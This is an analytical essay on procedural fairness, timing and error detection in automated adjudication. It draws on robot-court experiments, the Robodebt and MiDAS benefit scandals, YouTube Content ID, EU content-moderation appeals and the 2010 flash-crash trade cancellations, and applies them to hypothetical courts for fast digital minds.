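Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others suggests that people judge a court by how it treated them as well as by what it decided. Litigants who think the procedure was fair are more likely to accept the result and the court's authority. They want a chance to speak, partly to influence the decision and partly because listening to someone shows respect, so the chance can matter even when it doesn't change the outcome, as long as they believe the judge listened. They also want reasons, especially if they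 lost. In eBay's surveys, by contrast, users reported being satisfied only if they had won, though satisfaction with a refund may not measure the same thing as respect for a court.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether these findings hold when the judge is a machine. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith. Depending on the version, he wanted a refund for a camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. The story described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

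They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and reasoning that people could follow raised it by 0.31. A second experiment, in March 2021, gave 5,086 people only the bail story. The gap was 0.58 points, and the gains were 0.29 for a hearing and 0.30 for reasoning people could follow. The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment, derived from its regression results.

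| Decision-maker | No hearing | Hearing | Reasoning hard to follow | Reasoning easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Neither a hearing nor understandable reasoning was enough on its own to close the fairness gap between the algorithm and human judges. When the algorithm offered both, participants rated it about as fair as a human who offered neither. This comparison is realistic, because many human decisions involve no hearing and reasoning that nobody can follow. But participants rated a human who offered both as fairer than the algorithm, since these features helped human judges at least as much as they helped the algorithm.

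Chen and colleagues also asked why the algorithm scored lower. Participants' doubts about its accuracy explained an estimated 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness 27%, doubts about whether it understood John's perspective 12%, and doubts about whether John felt able to voice his arguments only 2%. If these estimates are right, better evidence that machine judges are accurate might lead more people to accept them. But the estimates rely on strong assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and evidence of accuracy is hard to produce for disputes without an agreed answer.

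The type of case affected scores more than whether a human or a machine decided it. When a human decided, the bail procedure scored 1.0 points higher than the camera arbitration, and the sentencing procedure scored 1.4 points higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust public courts more than private arbitration, though the stories also differed in many other ways. If so, a private platform might gain more from becoming a public court than from hiring human judges.

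The participants were Americans reading about someone else's case, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. Vos now believes that almost every litigant consults a language model before seeing a lawyer. This experience could have made people more or less willing to accept a machine judge. The experiments also never varied how long the decision took, so they can't show whether John would have trusted a two-second ruling less than one that took a week.

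Perceived fairness is also easier to fake than real fairness. A court could hold long hearings that never affected its decisions, or publish soothing explanations unrelated to how it made those decisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and in their experiments "interpretable" reasoning meant reasoning that an outsider could repeat to see how changing one fact would change the result, not just a plausible explanation. A reviewer could apply the same check to a real court by changing a fact that the judge called decisive and running the case again.

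### When judgment comes too early

Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, a philosophical paper about automated decisions, separates four aspects of their speed:

- *Duration* is how long the decision takes.
- *Timing* is when the decision comes, such as before a harmful act or after it.
- *Frequency* is how often the system judges someone.
- *Lived time* is how all this feels to the person it judges.

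Duration matters because the conduct being judged also takes time. In one of Susser's examples, someone posts a message calling another user a bastard and threatening to kill him. A filter that read it immediately would probably remove it. Later posts might reveal that the two are friends, and that one had just lured the other to a surprise party. The filter would have interpreted the words correctly, but the information it needed did not exist yet. Acting too soon can also end a conversation that would have led to a reconciliation.

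The designer and client could have the same problem. Suppose the client first responds to the failed program with a message refusing ever to pay. If a court treated this as final and ruled within a second, the parties would have had only seventeen subjective minutes to calm down. With a subjective week, which takes ten minutes by the clock, they might have agreed on a repair. How long a court must wait for context depends on how quickly the source can produce it. A fast court can let kilo-ems finish their argument without using much clock time, but it would have to wait far longer for a human witness or a new batch of ledgers.

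Algorithms make it easy to prevent an act instead of punishing it afterwards. The court could have a program block the client from selling the disputed software, so there would be no licences to unwind later. Susser draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that perfect enforcement locks in the errors of badly written rules. Perfect enforcement also blocks harmless breaches that the victim would have tolerated. For example, the designer might have welcomed the extra customers.

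More frequent checks can change the purpose of a judgment. A lender who reviews years of payments can forgive one missed bill, but a system that adjusts a score after every event gives the borrower less time to correct a mistake. The effect of speed depends on whether the judge or the person being judged is faster. A monitor that checked a kilo-em's accounts once a clock day would seem lax, because 2.7 subjective years would pass between checks. A kilo-em that assessed a human employee once in each of its own days would assess them every 86 seconds.

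Susser is openly speculating about lived time, but the idea fits Tyler's research. People need time to understand a decision before they can accept or challenge it. Vos likewise says humans take days or months to come to terms with an unwelcome outcome, even if a machine reaches it in seconds. A kilo-em would presumably need as much subjective time as a human, so a month of adjustment would take it 43 minutes of clock time, while a human who lost to it would still need the whole month.

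Slow courts can also be unfair, because delay does harm. If John Smith is innocent, every day spent considering his bail is another day in jail. According to Hogan Lovells' *Justice in the machine age*, Vos has also stressed the economic and psychological harm of slow justice. Susser does not claim that speed is always bad, and cites the American right to a speedy trial, which limits how long a court can take even if it has to leave out some relevant information. Courts should therefore distinguish the time people use to think, answer or find evidence from the time a case spends in a queue. Almost all of the 41 weeks that a small claim takes in England is probably queueing, and cutting that wait would not make the procedure less fair to the parties.

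### A timetable for two kilo-ems

The thirty subjective days suggested earlier for a whole case are enough for every element on the *Goldberg* list and an appeal. At *k* = 1,000, they take 43 minutes of clock time. The table shows one way to divide the thirty days when both parties are kilo-ems and all the evidence is digital.

| Stage | Subjective time | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Client gets notice, finds an advocate and answers | 10 days | 14.4 minutes |
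| Both sides exchange evidence and replies | 6 days | 8.6 minutes |
| Hearing | 1 day | 1.4 minutes |
| Judge decides and writes reasons | 3 days | 4.3 minutes |
| Loser reads the reasons and may appeal | 5 days | 7.2 minutes |
| A different judge reviews the case | 4 days | 5.8 minutes |
| Escrow program pays the winner | 1 day | 1.4 minutes |
| Total | 30 days | 43.2 minutes |

These periods are choices, and a court could set longer ones. Even with every period doubled, the case would end in under an hour and a half. If nobody appealed, the case would skip the review stage and end about six minutes sooner.

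Each deadline would run in the recipient's subjective time. For a client running at *k* = 125, one speed cluster below the designer, ten days would last 115 minutes of clock time, which the designer would experience as eighty days. If the client were human, the designer would experience the ten-day wait as 27 years. The court could shorten these waits as described earlier, by lending a digital client faster hardware or by pausing the designer while a human client responds.

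Notice must also reach the recipient while it is running. A kilo-em that had paused itself to save money could otherwise lose by default in a quarter of an hour. The court could require proof that the recipient was running before the response period began, subject to the clock-time limit discussed earlier.

An advocate would have to run at about the client's speed. An hour's consultation with a human lawyer would use up more than the entire thirty days. An advocate running a thousand times faster than its client could work for about seventeen hours in the minute the client took to read one page, so the client would be approving a strategy it had no chance to follow.

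Copying digital advocates would make good lawyers cheap, since one skilled advocate could serve thousands of clients at once. It could also put copies of the same advocate on both sides of a case. The copies would know each other's habits and might trust each other more than they trust their clients. Human law firms avoid acting for both sides, and a similar rule for digital advocates would probably need to cover recent copies too.

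The judge's reasons have to suit whoever reviews them. A reviewer that reads as humans do but runs at *k* = 1,000 would need about 24 seconds to read a 100,000-word judgment. A human reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours, or about nine subjective months for parties running at the same *k*. A 1,000-word summary would take the human four minutes, which is less than three subjective days for the parties. But the summary could leave out a weak step in the argument, so the human should also be able to question the judge and test its answers on altered versions of the case file.

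### A human judge for parties who are not human

Sir Geoffrey Vos said in February 2026, "Human judges must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives" (New Law Journal, *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age*, 2026). It is less clear that a human should make the final decision when both parties are digital.

One reason to keep a human judge is that few disputes would involve only digital minds. Digital minds would share electricity, land and property law with people, and a ruling about who owns a program could affect its human users. Fast courts would produce a thousand subjective years of precedent for every clock year, and if no case ever reached a human judge, people could lose track of the law that governs the machines around them. Digital judges might also share a bias that only a very different mind would notice. An emulation that remembers life as a human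 might want a human judge for the same reasons that Chen and colleagues' participants did.

But a human judge could be unfamiliar with the parties' way of life. A judge who has never lived beside a copy of themselves may struggle to say what a reasonable em would have understood by a promise to "do the work personally". Vos values judges who can empathise, which might be a reason to choose an em to judge a dispute between ems. A human might even have a conflict of interest, for instance if the case affected how much human owners had to pay digital workers. Human judges would also be slower, so a right to one would let any party delay the case.

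The parties' right to a human judge is separate from the public's interest in having one somewhere in the system. In the designer's case, neither party needs a human judge, and the fee is too small to justify the delay. People could protect their own interests by auditing samples and deciding which precedents should bind later courts, without holding up the designer's payment. The argument for a human judge is much stronger when an order would delete a mind or take property from a person. In those cases, the court can pause the mind or freeze the property while the human judge considers the case.

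Asking people what they think would not settle how digital minds should get justice. Chen and colleagues' participants were imagining a human defendant, in a country where people expect to see a human judge. They cite research finding that being denied a voice angers people more where they expect to have one. A mind that had always had digital judges might find a human one odd. Early emulations would probably share human attitudes at first, but those could change over a few subjective decades. A kilo-em would live through that time in days. There is even less reason to expect human preferences from AI systems that do not copy a human brain.

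Surveying the digital minds themselves would be better, but their answers would be hard to interpret. A developer could train an AI system to say that it accepts every ruling, much like the minds engineered to consent that worry Bostrom and Shulman. The court could look at behaviour instead, such as whether parties return to it when they have a choice, but training can shape behaviour too. It is also unclear how to count the answers. If a million copies of one mind prefer one kind of judge and a thousand unrelated minds prefer another, a survey that gives each mind one vote would show near-unanimity, although the million may have formed their opinion only once.

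## When automated decisions went wrong and how they were reversed

Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments judged an invented case, but governments in Australia and Michigan used software to make real decisions about people on benefits. A large share of those decisions were wrong, and the governments took years to pay the money back.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry's report. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the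 person had reported. If the average was higher, it raised a debt unless the person could explain the difference, for example with old payslips.

A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stop work, claim a benefit for the other thirteen fortnights and correctly report no income. Averaging spreads her earnings across the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$400 a fortnight, and she gets a bill for A$5,200 that she doesn't owe. Cases like hers were common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that many people on benefits don't work standard hours, and that the academic year doesn't line up with the tax year.

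Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that it raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

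Anyone who disputed a debt could ask the department to review it and then go to a tribunal. Some people never got that far because disability, disadvantage or distress kept them from answering the letters, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People who reached the tribunal often won, and its first tier ruled against averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. The department did not appeal those decisions to the second tier, which published its rulings, so each win helped only the person who had brought the case.

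In late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept using averages as the sole basis for debts for almost three more years. It stopped in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case. In 2020 it settled a class action and cut every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. Repayment came about three and a half years after the public criticism and more than five years after the lawyers' advice.

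Nobody re-examined each case to work out an error rate. Cancelling all the debts calculated by averaging treated every one as wrong, which was legally correct. Some people may have been overpaid, but averaging couldn't show which ones.

### MiDAS

Michigan used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to run its unemployment insurance. According to the magazine Government Technology, MiDAS decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some dating from 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that it flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93% of the findings the state reviewed were wrong. The state's unemployment agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people.

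Some of the accused faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, said the system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and could find them guilty if they didn't answer within ten days. A state audit described in FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Poor notice also kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld only 8% of the time.

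The state then reviewed about 28,000 further findings in which humans had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) records 6,872 reversals in the first 14,454 cases, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged the worker's wages over a whole quarter. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits, averaging made it look as if they had earned $500 a week while claiming. Australia made the same mistake by averaging over a longer period.

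The fall from 93% to 47.5% may show that staff caught some errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. People in the second group were not necessarily all innocent, because the agency reversed an averaged case unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers were slow to cooperate.

The first press warnings came in about spring 2015, when FOX 17 began reporting on false accusations, and Michigan stopped the automatic decisions within months. Repayment took much longer, and the agency was still refunding more than $20.8 million in August 2017, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A separate lawsuit for damages led to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

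| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Automated rule | Annual pay spread evenly over fortnights | Quarterly wages spread evenly over weeks, among other rules |
| Scale | About 433,000 people | 53,633 cases flagged |
| Result of review | Government cancelled all averaged debts | 93% of reviewed findings wrong without human backup; 47.5% reversed where humans took part |
| Public warnings | By the end of 2016 | About spring 2015 |
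| Automatic decisions ended | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| Repayment | From 2020 | 2017 |

The software wrongly averaged wages every time the pattern came up, whereas a careless official might have made the mistake in one case and a colleague might have handled the next properly. Both governments also made the accused disprove the average, sometimes with payslips several years old, although the governments could get records from employers far more easily. Most people never contested the result. Those who won got their money back, but the rule stayed in place. The people who decided appeals were not responsible for finding out why so many succeeded.

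### Content ID and the disputes nobody files

An automated system's error rate is much harder to find when nobody reviews the uncontested cases, as with YouTube's Content ID. Record labels, film studios and other approved owners give the system copies of their works. It scans every upload for matches and applies the owner's chosen response, which is usually to take the video's advertising revenue. In 2025, Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, about 79 a second, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes.

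A dispute goes first to the claimant, who has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. An uploader who loses can appeal, and 75% of those appeals succeeded. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where the claimant must sue or let the video stay up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

Even among disputed claims, the 67% may overstate how many were wrong. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* counts a dispute as resolved in the uploader's favor if the claimant released the claim or didn't answer in time. A record label might let a valid claim lapse because the video earned almost nothing.

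Even if every successful dispute did reveal an error, the overall rate would depend on the claims that nobody disputed:

overall error rate = (share disputed × error rate among disputed) + (share undisputed × error rate among undisputed).

In 2025, 0.51% of claims were disputed and 67.4% of those were wrong, so about 0.35% of all claims were both disputed and wrong. The error rate among undisputed claims is unknown. If they were all right, about one claim in 290 was wrong. If they were wrong as often as disputed ones, 67.4% of all claims were wrong, or 1.7 billion. YouTube has taken the low dispute rate as a sign that errors are rare. The digital rights group EFF rejects that inference, arguing that creators put up with Content ID because they can't afford to leave YouTube.

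To test Content ID for *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert privately uploaded several thousand videos whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They found the matching technology to be advanced and blame the errors on the rules about who may use the system. They attribute the false flags to "copyright trolls", who claim works they have no right to.

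The share of YouTube's claims that are wrong depends on how many uploads should not receive one, so it may not be 45%. If 100 of 1,000 uploads should not receive a claim, then at the measured rates Content ID would flag 45 of those and 495 of the other 900, and about 8% of its claims would be wrong. If half the uploads should not receive a claim, the share rises to 45%. The test videos weren't a random sample of YouTube, so nobody knows which mix is closer to the truth. But the test shows that false claims are far easier to produce than a dispute rate of 0.51% suggests.

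### Content decisions in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content, and to hear complaints. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion of these decisions from the 180 days to September 2026, or 21 million a day. Platforms described 43% of them as fully automated.

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook,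 Instagram and TikTok.

One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 59% for the 2,907 cases in which the centre saw the disputed content. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't provide the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Including those cases would raise the rate to 88%. The centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave reported content up, 52% of decisions to remove content, and 35% of the few account suspensions it could review.

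*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Of the cases where the platform should have supplied the removed content for a full review, User Rights decided 66% on the basis that information was missing. A platform that doesn't cooperate can therefore raise its own reversal rate without making worse decisions, much as unresponsive employers did in Michigan. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, though the figures on missing information do little to make it look good.

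Users who win often see no change, because dispute bodies such as User Rights and Appeals Centre Europe can't bind the platforms. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's handling of content ended up matching User Rights' decision nearly 90% of the time, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, matched it only about 13% of the time. The process is also slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which a kilo-em would experience as 178 years.

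A high reversal rate can coexist with a low error rate. TikTok reported that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights, while Appeals Centre Europe overturned 49% of the TikTok removals it reviewed. Both figures could be accurate if wronged users are much more likely to appeal. For example, if 24,000 of a million removals are wrong, and 5% of the wronged users appeal but only 0.12% of the others do, about half of the appeals will deserve to succeed. TikTok's figure also depends on the quality of its checks, which may share the software's errors.

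Reversal rates can also change even if the decisions stay the same. The nonprofit HateAid tested how platforms responded to complaints about their refusals to act on reported content. Arimont (2026) told the European Commission in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* that 24% of the complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Platforms may have become less willing to reverse their decisions, or the reports may have differed. Meta has since committed to making decisions easier to challenge. The Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If more people with weak cases then complain, Meta's reversal rate will fall.

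### Cancelled trades after the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American stock exchanges reversed thousands of machine-made trades within hours, without waiting for anyone to prove an individual case. The main account is a joint report by the staffs of two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor's program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in a market that was already falling. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, and prices collapsed. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software stopped futures trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover. Many shares kept falling, however. Trading firms had paused their programs, so some orders were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a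 cent and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. A kilo-em would have experienced the five-second pause as 83 minutes and the period from 2:40 to 3:00 as two weeks.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, agreed to cancel every trade from those twenty minutes whose price was at least 60% away from the share's price at 2:40. This undid more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They could do this partly because share trades then took three business days to settle, so the money had not yet changed hands.

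The exchanges already had rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades, but people chose the 60% cut-off afterwards. Somebody who had sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, but somebody who had sold it for $41 had to accept the loss. The cut-off could also cancel only one of a trader's two trades. If a trader had bought the share at $30 and resold it at $50, the purchase would be cancelled but the sale would stand. With the price back at $100, replacing the share would turn a $20 profit into a $50 loss. The regulators' report noted that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to buy in a crisis, when the market most needs buyers.

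In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that set the cut-offs in advance. Exchanges would generally cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price in an event involving more than twenty stocks, and at least 10% away in one involving five to twenty. The exchanges had also begun to pause trading for five minutes when a large company's shares moved 10% within five minutes.

The exchanges had advantages that Michigan's agency lacked. Everyone could see that a cent was the wrong price for a sound company, and the price at 2:40 provided an agreed standard. The agency had no similar standard for what an unemployed worker really earned in a given week. But the decision to apply one remedy to a whole class of trades didn't depend on those advantages. Australia eventually did the same when it cancelled all the averaged debts together.

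### How many errors pile up

If a faulty rule gets a fixed share of cases wrong, then

wrong decisions = cases per clock hour × share wrong × clock hours until someone stops the rule.

Suppose a million people each bring one case per subjective year, and a badly written rule makes the court decide 1% of cases wrongly. If they are kilo-ems, the court decides about 114,000 cases per clock hour and gets 1,140 of them wrong. The table compares these kilo-ems with a million humans.

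| Time until someone stops the rule | Wrong decisions, humans | Wrong decisions, kilo-ems |
|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes | About 1 | 820 |
| 1 day | 27 | 27,000 |
| 65 days, Appeals Centre Europe's average | 1,800 | 1.8 million |
| 3 years, roughly Robodebt after the outcry | 30,000 | 30 million |

In the last row, the court has wronged the average kilo-em thirty times, and too much would depend on those decisions to reverse them all. The numbers are invented, but the ratio between the columns holds for any population and error rate, as long as faster minds have disputes at the same subjective rate and the reviewer remains human.

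### What faster detection would have changed

An inspector could have exposed MiDAS's errors by checking very few cases. If 93% of its findings were wrong from the beginning, a random sample of twenty would have contained about nineteen errors. The system falsely accused about 30 people a day on average, so halting it after one week would have limited the total to roughly 200 instead of 20,000. Getting weekly wage records from reluctant employers might have taken a month, but the total would still have been only about 900. The inspector would have needed those records because checking the software's arithmetic against the same quarterly totals would have confirmed nearly every finding based on averaged wages.

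In Australia the mistake was already public by the end of 2016, and tribunal members kept pointing it out, so an audit would have given the department no new information. A rule about what happens after a successful appeal might have done more. For example, if the tribunal rejected a method of calculating debts, the department could have had to suspend every other case that used it until a higher court decided. If such a rule had stopped Robodebt at the end of 2016, it would have spared around 285,000 of the 433,000 people affected, assuming the debts arose at a steady pace. If the higher court had then approved income averaging, the government would still have collected its money, but later.

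Appeals have to be grouped by the reason for reversal for this to work. A high reversal rate alone is a poor sign of a faulty rule, as the TikTok example shows. But when 72% of reversals have the same cause, as in Michigan's second review, the rule is probably at fault. A program could group appeals this way as they arrived if reviewers recorded why they reversed each decision. Grouping is less useful where people are poorly notified, because they can't appeal decisions they don't know about.

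A random sample of 10,000 of Content ID's 2.5 billion claims would give a better estimate of the overall error rate than all 12.8 million disputes. If 5% of the sample were wrong, the true rate would very probably be between 4.5% and 5.5%. Checking who owns each work in the sample would be slow, but far quicker than checking every claim.

Outsiders can't run a similar audit with the EU's database, because it contains descriptions of the decisions but not the content. The descriptions can also arrive late. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that the median delay for the second half of 2025 was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, which sent almost nothing for the first 56 days. All eight platforms they studied had inconsistent or incomplete data. Anyone monitoring kilo-ems through such a feed would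 learn of a fault decades after it began, in the kilo-ems' subjective time.

In the invented court for a million kilo-ems, digital auditors could check a random 1% of decisions at the speed of the judges. They would need about 500 checks to find five errors with a common cause. This would take 26 minutes by the clock, and by then the court would have made about 500 wrong decisions. If the auditors had to wait for a human official to approve a halt at the end of an eight-hour working day, the court would make another 9,000 wrong decisions.
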